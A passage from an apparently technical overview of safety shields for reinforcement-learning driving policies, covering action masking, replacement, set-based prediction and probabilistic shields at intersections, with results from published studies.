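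PPO does not produce the inflated values of the lorry example in the same way, because its value estimates come from the returns collected under the masked policy, with no maximum over actions that the car cannot take. As in a masked DQN, the network receives no training signal about an action in states where the mask forbids it, so the 0.60 for changing left can stay at 0.60 indefinitely.

### Masks in lane-change research

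In 2017, Mukadam, Cosgun and colleagues introduced masking to lane changes, calling it Q-masking. Their DQN had to reach a highway exit as quickly as possible. *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the mask as acting on the network's output Q-values to incorporate prior knowledge, constraints and information from the low-level controller. The network then doesn't have to learn by trial and error rules that an engineer can easily code, such as that a car in the leftmost lane cannot change left.

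In *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018) trained a policy without masking and applied rules only when the trained policy drove. They argued that a network can still occasionally choose a bad action it has learned to avoid, because of noise in its observations or in the learned model. Their DQN took a rendered view from above as input and drove routes with two-way traffic, a signalled intersection and 32 other vehicles. The milder of two masks blocked lane changes while the car was moving slowly in the lane its route required. The stricter one also kept the car out of the opposite lane and the cycle lane.

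Liu and colleagues trained each version ten times and tested every run on 100 episodes. The median goal-reaching rate was 83% without a mask, 84.5% with the milder mask and 90% with the stricter one. The stricter mask also lowered the average speed by about 1.5%. When the policy could also make its next decision sooner after keeping its lane than after changing it, the stricter mask reached 90.5% and the average speed was slightly higher than without a mask. The masks enforce rules of good conduct but do not check for collisions, which Liu and colleagues left to the trajectory planner. One episode in ten still failed because the car crashed, ended up in a dead-end lane or entered an intersection from the wrong lane.

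Also in 2018, Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues added a safe-distance check to the output of a lane-change DQN. The check tests actions in order of Q-value, highest first, until one passes. The car therefore takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value, as it would with a mask, but the shield often needs to test only one action instead of all of them. Alshiekh and colleagues had already proposed a similar ranking for their shields. Kalweit and colleagues classify both the 2017 and 2018 designs as masking only the choice of action, which leaves them open to the problem in the lorry example.

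Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints*, compared a DQN constrained by rules with the DQN alone and the rules alone. The combination did best, though ten test runs are too few to show much about rare crashes.

Kalweit and colleagues then moved the constraints into the Q-update. They compared this method on small MDPs with Q-learning that used an infinite penalty for unsafe states. The masked update needed 25% fewer samples to find the best policy when the MDP had one tempting unsafe branch, and up to 90% fewer when it had ten. The mask removes all the unsafe branches from the start, whereas a learner trained with penalties has to discover each one.

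In driving, a constrained DQN trained in SUMO with rules on safety, comfort and keeping right did better than adding penalties to the reward, masking actions only when selecting them, or using Lagrangian methods, which add constraint violations to the training loss with an adjustable weight. The constrained DQN also learned from HighD, 147 hours of overhead recordings of German motorways. It can learn from recordings without driving because the code can compute the permitted actions for a recorded state as easily as for a simulated one.

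Some of their rules cover several decisions, such as making fewer than two lane changes in 10 seconds. For these, a second network predicts how often the current policy would break the rule within a fixed horizon, and the mask removes actions whose predicted rate is too high. Such a mask is only as reliable as the prediction, so it suits comfort rules better than collision checks.

### Masking, replacement and projection

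A shield that acts after the policy can correct an unsafe action in two main ways. It can replace the action with any safe one, either drawn at random or supplied by a fail-safe controller, or it can project the action onto the nearest safe one. For example, suppose a policy can choose any steering angle from −10 to 10 degrees, the shield has verified only −4 to 4 as safe, and the policy chooses 8. Projection changes the angle to 4, while replacement could produce any angle from −4 to 4.

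- Replacement might give any angle between −4 and 4, or the fail-safe controller's angle.
- Projection gives 4 degrees.
- Masking, in the form that Krasowski and colleagues propose for continuous actions, shrinks the whole range to fit the safe one, so 8 becomes 3.2. It also changes choices that were already safe: 2 degrees becomes 0.8.

Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which tactical actions often lack. For example, neither braking nor keeping the lane is obviously closer to a left lane change. For most of the policies here, the choice is therefore between masking and replacement.

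Krasowski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on the control tasks of balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They combined the shields with five learning algorithms, including DQN and PPO, and trained each combination ten times. All the shields used the same set of safe states, from which some action can always keep the system safe despite bounded disturbances.

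No shielded run violated the safety limits, but the unshielded algorithms still did after their training had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and needed far fewer interventions than projection. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a suitable controller already exists. Small numerical errors can leave the optimisation without a solution, and each projected action lies on the boundary of the safe set, which often leaves even less room at the next step. A car would have the same problem if its shield kept returning it to exactly the minimum safe distance.

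The benchmark is weaker evidence against masking. Its continuous mask works only if the safe actions fill a box centred on the full range, and it discards every safe action outside that box. A mask over five tactical actions doesn't discard safe actions this way, and Krasowski and colleagues found discrete masking easy to implement and effective. The intervention rates are also not comparable, because for masking they measured the size of the remaining action set instead of the share of changed actions.

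Neither task involves traffic, and the few comparisons from driving have mixed results. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2021 cruise-control study in which masking converged slightly faster than projection. They also cite a 2022 motion-planning study by Xiao Wang in which a masked policy reached its goal less often than a projected one, possibly because the masked policy had only three actions to choose from.

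Replacement takes less computing time than masking. Masking checks every action, while replacement checks only the chosen action and, if it is unsafe, finds one safe substitute. The difference hardly matters with five actions and a distance formula, but it can matter when each check involves simulating the surrounding traffic.

The substitute action must also be safe, but many designs do not check that it is. *Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) predicts the paths of neighbouring cars by assuming that they keep their speed and lane. If the ego vehicle's planned path comes too close to one of them, the low-level controller rejects the lane change and continues on its current trajectory. This works when the danger is in the next lane, but if the car ahead is braking hard, the current trajectory may be the most dangerous option.

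### What to store after a replacement

When a shield replaces an action, the developer has to decide which action the training code records. Suppose the DQN chooses to change left, the shield makes the car keep its lane, and the car receives a reward of 0.8. The next state and the reward result from keeping the lane, but the code can store them in several ways.

| Stored action | Stored reward | What the network learns about changing left here |
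|---|---|---|
| Lane left (proposed) | 0.8 | It is worth the same as keeping the lane |
| Lane left (proposed) | 0.8 minus a penalty | It is worth less than keeping the lane |
| Keep lane (executed) | 0.8 | Nothing |

Another option is to store both the proposed action, with a penalty, and the executed action. With a mask, there is no need to choose which to store, because the proposed action is always the one executed.

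Storing the executed action gives the most accurate record of what happened on the road. A DQN can use this record because Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from actions that its current policy would not have chosen. PPO is on-policy and assumes that its data come from the current policy, so executed actions that the policy did not choose distort its updates. Even in a DQN, storing the executed action does not correct the estimated value of the forbidden action, so the learning target needs a mask to keep that value from spreading to other estimates.

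Storing the proposed action without a penalty treats the shield as part of the environment. When the shield replaces a left lane change with keeping the lane, training credits the outcome to the proposed lane change. The resulting values are correct as long as the shield stays in place, but they do not discourage the policy from proposing unsafe actions.

In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, the penalised proposal gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. It even beat the average of the unshielded algorithms. Storing the executed action helped projection but made replacement worse, most clearly with PPO. This is probably because replacement moves the action further from anything the policy would have chosen. The researchers recommend using the penalty where possible, and storing the executed action only with off-policy methods such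 as DQN. A constant penalty was enough in their tasks, but they warn that the learner might exploit it in others.

Penalties have accompanied good results in driving too, but few studies separate their effect from that of the override. Yavas, Kumbasar and Ure (2020), in *A New Approach for Tactical Decision Making in Lane Changing*, trained Rainbow, an improved DQN, to change lanes until the car was back at its desired speed. Their safety layer overrode lane changes into an occupied lane and gave a reward of −1 each time. With eight surrounding cars, the share of solved episodes rose from 96% to 99%, and the reward settled after 200,000 training steps instead of a million. With 20 cars, mixed driving styles and noisy measurements, the share rose from 82% to 92%. In this harder test, the agent with the safety layer also received input from a blind-spot sensor, so the gain reflects the override,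 the penalty and the sensor together, and the penalty's share is unknown.

The intersection study by Zhang and colleagues gives cleaner evidence because the same penalty helped when the braking override was in place and did harm when it was not.

Ye and colleagues combined replacement and a penalty with PPO for a car that had to change lanes before an exit in dense traffic. In testing, the collision rate was 0.5% and the success rate 99.15%. Two rule-based drivers had collision rates of 6.3% and 7.1%. A larger minimum gap eliminated collisions for one of them but reduced its success rate to below 70%. The study did not test PPO alone, so the shield's contribution is unknown. The shield clearly missed some dangers, because collisions still occurred during training, at a rate that fell from around 20% to 2%.

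### Faster learning and dependence on the shield

Several of these studies found that a shield speeds up learning, as Alshiekh and colleagues did with their car circling a block. One reason is that the learner has fewer actions to try. Another is that an unshielded learner's early crashes end its episodes, so it sees mostly the first few seconds of a drive. Krasowski and colleagues found that shielded training started from a higher reward and converged about as fast as unshielded training or faster. They also note that shielding could be a disadvantage, because an unshielded learner sometimes learns more about how its environment behaves by trying unsafe actions and observing the results.

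A shield can also hide what a policy has failed to learn. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, tested lane keeping in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, with a 200-point penalty for leaving the road. One policy, trained with a precomputed shield of the kind Alshiekh and colleagues introduced, kept the car on the road but often let momentum carry it very close to the right-hand edge. Politowicz and colleagues believe the policy relied on the shield as a "crutch" for control and did not learn the consequences of its actions. In the video game FlappyBird, a policy with the same type of shield took no unsafe actions but never learned to play.

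Their own shield instead sped up learning. When the car was more than halfway from the centre of the road to the edge, the shield blocked steering further outwards and reversed the steering angle. The shielded learner converged in 40 episodes, while the unshielded one needed far more. In a pole-balancing task, the shielded learner converged in 200 episodes, while an unshielded DQN variant had not converged after 500.

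The two shields differed in how they recorded interventions. The precomputed shield credited the reward to the action that the policy first chose, with no penalty, while the new one credited it to the action that the car executed. As the storage table shows, the first method teaches the network that an unsafe proposal is as good as its safe substitute, which could by itself produce the dependence that Politowicz and colleagues describe. But the lane-keeping comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the precomputed shield also required a simplified task with five steering actions, and the new shield blocked some inefficient actions as well as unsafe ones. The researchers inferred dependence in that comparison from a pattern in the driving and did not test the policies with the shields removed.

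What happens on removal depends on how the policy was trained:

- **With a mask.** The network has never received feedback on forbidden actions in the states where the mask applied. In the lorry example, a DQN without its mask would immediately change left into the car alongside, because that action still has a value of 10. The PPO policy would do so 60% of the time.
- **With replacement and no penalty.** If the code stored the proposed action, an unsafe choice and its substitute have about the same value, so small estimation errors decide between them.
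- **With replacement and a penalty.** The policy has a reason to avoid unsafe choices and will usually do so in familiar traffic. The penalty only reflects how bad an intervention was in training, however, and can be much too small for a crash.

In each case, the policy may also reach states that the shield had always prevented, such as driving 2 metres behind a lorry, and its training never covered how to recover from them.

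The intervention rate at the end of training directly measures how much the policy depends on the shield. If the shield never changes an action in testing, the policy would have driven the same way without it, at least in that traffic. The rate can depend heavily on which action is stored during training. In the pendulum experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, which used projection and a PPO policy with discrete actions, the shield still changed 28% of actions in the final tests when training had stored the executed action. When training had stored the proposed action with a penalty, the rate was 0.00. For a masked driving policy, the equivalent measure is how often the action with the highest unmasked Q-value is forbidden. An engineer can log this without removing the mask or risking a crash.

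## Checking every possible movement of other traffic

Set-based prediction computes every position that another vehicle could occupy at each future moment, given limits on how it can move. The shield accepts an action only if the ego vehicle's planned path, followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre, avoids all of these positions. The safety tests described earlier instead compare distances along a lane or forecast a single path for each neighbouring car, and that forecast is wrong as soon as the driver does something else.

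### From an acceleration limit to a set of positions

Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, extend SPOT, a prediction tool from the Technical University of Munich. Its simplest model treats a vehicle as a point that can accelerate in any direction at up to a_max. After t seconds, a vehicle that started at position p₀ with velocity v₀ must be inside a circle around the point it would have reached at constant velocity:

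$$\left\| p(t) - (p_0 + v_0 t) \right\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, a_{\max}\, t^2$$

With the default limit of 8 m/s², the radius is 4 metres after one second, 16 metres after two and 36 metres after three. The tool then adds the size of the vehicle and the uncertainty in its measured position. It also computes the sets for whole intervals of time, so it cannot miss a collision between two checked moments.

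The circle contains many movements that a real car cannot or may not make, so the tool applies further limits. By default, it assumes that vehicles do not reverse, leave the road or exceed the speed limit by more than 20%, and that above 7 m/s their engines give less acceleration the faster they go. Vehicles also may not cut in at less than a safe distance from the ego vehicle. Each limit produces a set that contains everything the vehicle could lawfully do, so the overlap of all the sets does too. Leaving out a limit therefore makes the prediction more cautious but never unsafe. For a car travelling at 25 m/s, the circle extends from 39 to 111 metres ahead after three seconds, and the engine limit alone reduces the far end to 84 metres.

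Any guarantee depends on traffic staying within these limits. Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction in a BMW on four drives near Munich in 2019 and counted how often traffic violated them. Motor vehicles exceeded the acceleration limit in 0.03% of cases, and pedestrians exceeded their much lower limit of 1 m/s² in 6.9%. Noisy measurements and gaps in the map data explain most of the violations. When the tool detects a violation, it loosens the limit for that vehicle or pedestrian.

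### Why a stored fail-safe manoeuvre is enough

A path can avoid every predicted position of other traffic for three seconds and still end with the car travelling at 20 m/s, five metres behind a stationary lorry. The fail-safe manoeuvre at the end of the path therefore has to finish in a state where the car can remain safe. *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek and Althoff, 2018) defines the invariably safe set as the collision-free states from which the car can remain collision-free for ever. Standing still behind a stopped car is one such state.

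Pek and Althoff find the other invariably safe states by working backwards. If the car can reach an invariably safe state without entering any position that traffic might occupy, its present state is invariably safe too. The set of these states plays the same role as the winning region of Alshiekh and colleagues, but the car computes it while driving, for the traffic around it. The full set takes too long to compute, so they use a smaller one, made up of states that keep a safe distance to the vehicle ahead and states from which the car can still swerve into a free lane. The time needed to compute this smaller set grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles.

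At each decision, the shield plans a path for an action, attaches a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in the invariably safe set, and compares both with the predicted positions. An induction over decisions shows that this prevents collisions:

1. The car starts with a fail-safe manoeuvre that has passed the check.
2. If a new action passes, the car drives the new path and stores the manoeuvre attached to it.
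3. If no action passes, the car carries out the manoeuvre it already has.

The last step works only if the stored manoeuvre, which the shield checked against an older prediction, is still safe. That prediction covered every movement the other vehicles could make until the manoeuvre ended. They have since made one of those movements, so the positions they can still reach are a subset of those predicted. The manoeuvre therefore still avoids them, and it ends in a state where the car can stay safe. This argument fails if the car starts without a valid manoeuvre, if a vehicle exceeds the assumed limits, or if a vehicle appears that the prediction did not include.

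As with the RSS distance, the required gap grows with the length of time an action commits the car. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and is about to move in behind a car travelling at 25 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s². If it must complete a two-second lane change before braking, the gap must be at least 77 metres. If it could start braking after 0.4 seconds, 29 metres would be enough.

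### Lane changes on recorded motorways

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff used this check to mask a PPO policy in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020). They split 5.1 hours of the HighD motorway recordings into scenarios of about 12.5 seconds. In each scenario, they replaced one car with the ego vehicle and set the replaced car's final position as the goal. They trained the policy on 80% of the scenarios and tested it on the rest.

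The policy chose between changing left, changing right and continuing in its lane. For each action, a conventional planner generated a path, allowing 2 seconds for a lane change. The shield then added full braking to the end of the path, only to check that the path ended in an invariably safe state. The car never carries out this braking. If no action passed, a cruise control system proven to follow safely took over. The shielded and unshielded policies received the same reward, which penalised collisions and short distances.

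Krasowski and colleagues trained two kinds of network, a recurrent one that keeps information from earlier moments and a plain one that does not. They also tested each policy in the condition it had not trained in.

| Training | Testing | Collision rate (recurrent / plain) | Goal-reaching rate (recurrent / plain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | No shield | 1.3% / 0.8% | 95.0% / 97.1% |
| Shield | Shield | 0% / 0% | 87.5% / 75.4% |
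| Shield | No shield | 23% / 27% | 25% / 62% lower than for the unshielded policies |
| No shield | Shield | 0% / 0% | About 87% for both |

The shield eliminated collisions but lowered the goal-reaching rate by 7.5 percentage points for the recurrent network and 21.7 for the plain one. Mean speeds stayed close to those of the recorded drivers. A shielded car may have been unable to reach some goals, because the recorded drivers sometimes followed other vehicles at less than the safe distance. Krasowski and colleagues note that the shielded policies are most cautious in dense traffic, where the predicted sets leave little free road.

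The third row shows how much a masked policy can depend on its shield. Policies trained with the shield crashed in about a quarter of the scenarios when they ran without it.

Adding the shield only after training worked at least as well as training with it. By contrast, in the small MDPs of Kalweit and colleagues, adding the mask after training left the policy on a worse branch. The results may differ because the driving scenarios require little planning around the mask, since the recorded drivers changed lanes in only about one scenario in ten.

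Training with the shield was also slow. Each step took 5.46 seconds, compared with 0.112 seconds without it, because the mask needs a path for every action. Shielded training converged in a third as many steps but took about 16 times as long overall. A later shield by Wang and Althoff takes the action the policy has chosen and checks the resulting trajectory.

### Crossing urban intersections

Paths cross at an intersection, so keeping a distance along the lane is not enough. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extended the shield to this case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (2022). They used recordings from the inD collection of two four-way intersections, Bendplatz and Frankenburg, and a T-junction, Heckstraße, all in Aachen, Germany. They made 1,966, 1,904 and 959 scenarios from the three sites, again by replacing one recorded vehicle, and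 kept 30% of each set for testing.

The policy has 64 actions. Of these, 63 combine one of three lane choices, one of three directions at the next junction and one of seven accelerations between −4 and 4 m/s², and the last is the fail-safe manoeuvre. The car normally chooses an action every 0.4 seconds. The shield has two possible fail-safe manoeuvres. The car either brakes as hard as possible to a stop, or accelerates as hard as possible until it has left the intersection and then stops.

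An action must pass two checks. The lane check requires the car's whole path to stay in the invariably safe braking set, which is the part of the invariably safe set where the car obeys the speed limit and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. For a lane change, this check also covers the vehicles in the target lane.

The intersection check uses conflict zones, the areas where the ego vehicle's lane overlaps a lane that another vehicle could take. For each vehicle within 50 metres, the shield computes the earliest time that vehicle could reach the zone and treats the zone as blocked from then on. The ego vehicle must either leave the zone by that time or stay out of it.

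This check is strict. Suppose another car is 30 metres from the zone and travelling at 10 m/s. At constant speed it would arrive after 3 seconds, but if it accelerated at 8 m/s² it could arrive after 1.8 seconds. A stationary ego vehicle that has to travel 15 metres to clear the zone needs 1.9 seconds even if it also accelerates at 8 m/s², so it must wait. This applies even if the other driver is required to give way, because the check contains no right-of-way rules.

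Krasowski and colleagues trained a policy with both checks, one with each check alone, and a baseline with neither. All four excluded meaningless actions, such as changing into a lane that does not exist. The table gives the goal-reaching rate on the test scenarios, with the collision rate in brackets.

| Version | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
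| Lane check only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Intersection check only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both checks | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

With both checks, the car caused no collisions but completed less than a third of its trips. Most of the others presumably ran out of time. Krasowski and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to the conservative parameters that the guarantee requires. The intersection check accounts for much of the loss, because on its own it lowered the completion rate by 14 to 23 percentage points.

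At the two four-way intersections, the lane check alone raised the goal-reaching rate by about 10 points and reduced collisions. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the policy learns better when it has fewer, safer actions to choose from. At Heckstraße, the lane check raised the goal-reaching rate slightly on the training scenarios but lowered it on the test scenarios, where the collision rate also rose from 1.4% to 2.4%. That test set has only about 290 scenarios, so the increase is from roughly four crashes to seven, too few to show that the check did harm.

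### What the urban test left out

The 0% collision rate applies to a selected set of situations. Krasowski and colleagues gave the shield exact positions and speeds with no hidden vehicles, and they excluded the following:

- **Pedestrians and cyclists.** They removed both from the recordings.
- **A fourth, more complex junction.** The shield did not take signs and traffic lights into account, so at Neuköllner Straße the shielded car mostly stopped and could not reach its goal.
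- **Unsafe starting states.** They discarded scenarios in which the ego vehicle did not start in an invariably safe state.
- **Vehicles that appear nearby at the start.** A vehicle that enters the recording close to the ego vehicle during the first planning cycle is missing from the first check, so they discarded these scenarios too.
- **Collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause.** They left these out of the collision rate, for example when another vehicle ran into the ego vehicle from behind.

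The induction does not cover unsafe starts or vehicles that appear from nowhere, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as proved when the proof's assumptions hold. A car on a real road cannot discard situations that violate those assumptions.

The method, like RSS, aims only to keep the ego vehicle from causing accidents. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls this aim legal safety. Collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause are therefore excluded, as they were in the highway study.

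Replayed cars cannot react, so counting every rear-end collision would make the shield look more dangerous than it is. However, excluding them all as the following car's fault can hide real danger, because a shield that often brakes hard would cause some rear-end crashes in traffic with human drivers.

Replay distorts the other results in both directions too. A real driver might slow down to let the ego vehicle in, so it might reach its goal more often in live traffic. But the recorded drivers were reacting to the human driver whose place the ego vehicle takes, and they left room for that car. They also never accelerate to close a gap when the ego vehicle signals or hesitates. Replay therefore rarely tests the shield against the hostile or careless reactions that its worst-case sets allow for.

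### Reducing the caution with rules and tighter predictions

Assuming that other drivers obey traffic rules makes the predicted sets smaller. On the drives near Munich, Koschi and Althoff computed a safe trajectory for most recorded situations. In one of the few exceptions, the prediction left out the rule that an oncoming vehicle had to give way, so it included that vehicle crossing the ego vehicle's lane, and no safe path remained. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff expect such rules to help at crowded intersections, and report that preliminary experiments at the excluded junction support this. But the guarantee then no longer covers a driver who ignores the right of way.

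In *SanDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) found that rules binding the ego vehicle had the opposite effect in highway-env. Their driver is a language model, but the checker tests its tactical actions as it would those of a learned policy. They compared set-based prediction with the assumption that other cars keep their speed. They also tested rules requiring the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance, avoid needless hard braking and respect the speed limit. The ranges cover three traffic settings with 30 runs each.

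| Prediction | Rules for the ego vehicle | Runs without a collision | Mean distance | Time steps in fail-safe braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | No | 73–83% | 94–114 m | 6.5–7.3% |
| Set-based | No | 100% | 86–114 m | 3.8–7.9% |
| Constant speed | Yes | 97–100% | 68–84 m | 25–26% |
| Set-based | Yes | 100% | 70–86 m | 26–27% |

Without the extra rules, set-based prediction eliminated collisions and reduced the distance travelled by 1 to 12%, a much smaller reduction than in the urban study. The car could revise its decision every 0.2 seconds, which keeps the required gaps short, and the surrounding cars reacted to it. With the rules, the car travelled about a fifth less and spent a quarter of its time steps in fail-safe braking. Most runs began with the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead, so it first had to brake to restore the gap. Each run lasted only six seconds, so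 this initial braking weighs heavily in the averages.

A learner can also take rules into account before a violation is close. In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) reward a network according to how far the car is from breaking German motorway rules. A motion planner then uses the network's output as its cost function. On recorded German motorway traffic, the method predicted and prevented violations beyond the planner's horizon. Because the rules enter through a learned cost, the planner is not guaranteed to obey them.

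Tighter predictions have produced the clearest gain in speed. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the physical acceleration limit with one learned from each driver. Its planner, which uses no reinforcement learning, records the accelerations it observes and fits the smallest ellipse around them. When a driver's acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the planner enlarges the ellipse and recomputes the positions that the driver could reach. It plans a preferred path and a contingency path that avoids all of these positions.

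In a test on recorded American motorway traffic with a sudden cut-in, the planner averaged 19.3 m/s with learned limits and 15.8 m/s with a fixed limit of 3 m/s², without a collision in either case. A version that relied on a single forecast averaged 19.9 m/s but crashed in 27.27% of runs. The learned limits thus recovered most of the speed lost with the fixed limit, but the smallest distance to another vehicle fell from 6.5 metres to 1.5. The 27.27% crash rate and the 18.18% reported for another planner correspond to three and two crashes in 11 runs, so the sample may be very small.

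The guarantee now holds only while each driver stays within the learned ellipse. In the test, the ellipse initially allowed for braking at only about 0.2 m/s², which changes a car's position by 0.4 metres in two seconds. A driver who suddenly brakes at 6 m/s² ends up 12 metres behind the position expected at constant speed in that time, and the planner enlarges the ellipse only after observing the braking. Starting with an ellipse that includes the hardest possible braking would restore the worst-case guarantee, but it would also make the planner as cautious as before.

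## Computing collision probabilities for intersection crossings

The set-based shield at the Aachen junctions guarded against every possible movement of other traffic. A probabilistic shield also accounts for how likely each movement is. It permits an action if the car's probability of finishing the crossing without a collision can still exceed a safety threshold λ, such as 0.9999. Calculating this probability requires an MDP with known transition probabilities, so someone has to specify how other road users behave.

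In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) built a shield of this kind for a left turn at an intersection without signals, where the ego vehicle may meet another car, a pedestrian or both.

### A traffic model on a grid

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the first step is to divide them into a grid. Bouton and colleagues used steps of 2 metres for positions along a lane, 2 m/s for the speeds of vehicles and 1 m/s for those of pedestrians. A road user's state also includes its lane and route, such as going straight or turning left. This gives 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for another car and 145 for a pedestrian. The combined grid has about 30,000 states with only a pedestrian, 162,000 with only another car and 23 million with both.

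The model then assigns a probability to each possible next state. The pedestrian is equally likely to stand still, walk at 1 m/s or walk at 2 m/s during any step. The other car gives way to a crossing pedestrian, checks the time to collision before turning left across traffic, and otherwise follows the Intelligent Driver Model. The model then adds −1, 0 or 1 m/s² to the car's acceleration at random. If a road user is absent, a new one appears at the next step with a probability of 0.7, which keeps the intersection busy. The ego vehicle follows a fixed path and chooses only its acceleration, from −4, −2, 0 and 2 m/s².

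The shield takes the other car's route as given, so it does not have to predict whether that car will turn. Accounting for drivers' unknown intentions or for hidden vehicles requires a different kind of model.

### From the model to a set of permitted actions

Bouton and colleagues state the task in temporal logic:

$$\neg\,\text{collision}\;\;\mathsf{U}\;\;\text{goal}$$

The symbol U means "until". A drive satisfies the formula if the car reaches the goal, a point 20 metres from the intersection, and has no collision before then.

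Let W(s, a) be the highest probability of satisfying the formula that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s. It is 1 in goal states and 0 in collision states. Everywhere else, with T for the transition probabilities,

$$W(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} W(s',a')$$

This is the Bellman equation without step rewards or discounting, and value iteration solves it. The program first sets W to 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else. It then computes the right-hand side for every state and action, replaces the old values with the results, and repeats until the values stop changing.

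Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at the line while another car approaches. Crossing now succeeds with probability 0.98. If the ego vehicle waits one step, there is a 60% chance that the other car will have passed, after which crossing succeeds with probability 0.99995, and a 40% chance that nothing will have changed.

| Round of value iteration | W for crossing now | W for waiting |
|---|---|---|
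| 1 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99197 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.99676 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.99992 |
| Limit | 0.98 | 0.99995 |

In round 2, the value of waiting is 0.6 × 0.99995 + 0.4 × 0.98. Later rounds replace the 0.98 with the value of waiting again, which is higher.

The shield permits every action whose value exceeds the threshold:

$$P(s) = \{\,a : W(s,a) > \lambda\,\}$$

With λ = 0.9999, the car in the example may wait but may not cross. If no action exceeds λ, the permitted set is empty and the car takes the action with the highest W. This can happen even if the car has obeyed the shield throughout, because a permitted action can still lead to a dangerous state with small probability.

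The car's position and speed rarely match a grid point exactly, so the shield interpolates. For example, a car at 13 metres travelling at 5 m/s is midway between the four grid points that pair 12 or 14 metres with 4 or 6 m/s, so the shield averages their values. Bouton and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold to allow for the interpolation error.

The permitted set then masks the DQN's actions, including during exploration. The published pseudocode masks only the choice of action and omits the learning target, so the DQN may still have the problem in the lorry example.

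### The left turn in simulation

Bouton and colleagues set λ to 0.9999 and ran four policies through 10,000 simulated crossings each. The policies were a plain DQN, a shielded DQN, a hand-written rule similar to the one the other cars followed, and a policy that picks at random among the permitted actions. The table gives each policy's collision rate and the average number of time steps it took to reach the goal.

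| Policy | Pedestrian only | Car only | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random permitted action | 0.00%, 77.06 steps | 0.00%, 76.28 steps | 0.00%, 87.30 steps |
| Hand-written rule | 0.05%, 41.83 steps | 2.18%, 26.62 steps | 3.62%, 42.05 steps |
| Plain DQN | 0.63%, 22.71 steps | 0.20%, 14.80 steps | 0.96%, 22.16 steps |
| Shielded DQN | 0.00%, 17.24 steps | 0.00%, 22.44 steps | 0.00%, 28.47 steps |

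With a car and a pedestrian, the shielded DQN avoided all collisions but took 28% more steps than the plain DQN, which crashed 96 times. The hand-written rule was slower and more dangerous than either DQN.

When the only other road user was a pedestrian, the shielded DQN was also the fastest policy, possibly because of the reward. A plain DQN has to balance speed against a collision penalty, and it may learn to wait for pedestrians it is in no danger of hitting. The shielded DQN hardly ever receives the penalty, so in effect it only has to learn to be quick. But when the other road user was a car, shielding increased the number of steps by 52%.

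The random policy gives the clearest evidence for the shield. It has no learned behavior for avoiding collisions, yet with the shield it had none in 30,000 crossings. The shielded DQN also had no collisions during training with a car and a pedestrian.

Bouton and colleagues also trained plain DQNs with collision penalties from 1 to 5 and various per-step penalties, but none matched the shielded policies on both safety and speed. With a collision penalty of 5, the car never left its starting position. A collision penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy among those at least as fast as choosing permitted actions at random.

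The simulated road users in the test followed the same behaviour models that the shield used to compute its probabilities, so the results do not show what happens when those models are wrong. The 10,000 crossings without a crash are also too few to confirm a success probability of 0.9999, and Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions.

Solving the combined model, which has 23 million states, would have taken a lot of computation. Bouton and colleagues instead computed one set of permitted actions for avoiding the other car and another for avoiding the pedestrian, and allowed the ego vehicle only actions in both sets. If there were none, it braked hard, which they describe as always safe in this scenario. However, an action in both sets can still be unsafe, because at the next step the ego vehicle might be able to avoid the other car only by accelerating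 and the pedestrian only by braking. The threshold of 0.9999 therefore does not necessarily hold for the combined case.

### Why small permitted risks add up

W(s, a) assumes that the car behaves as safely as possible after the current action. However, a learned policy can take another slightly risky action at the next step, which the shield evaluates separately.

Suppose the ego vehicle is following a lorry so closely that it has a 0.00009 chance of crashing in each step, and otherwise ends up in the same state. It could drop back at any time and be completely safe. Staying close for one step therefore has a success probability of 0.99991, and a shield with λ = 0.9999 permits it. At the next step the shield permits it again, for the same reason. After n steps, the probability of a crash is

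$$1 - (1 - 0.00009)^n$$

This is about 0.9% after 100 steps and 8.6% after 1,000, although the threshold appears to limit it to 0.01%.

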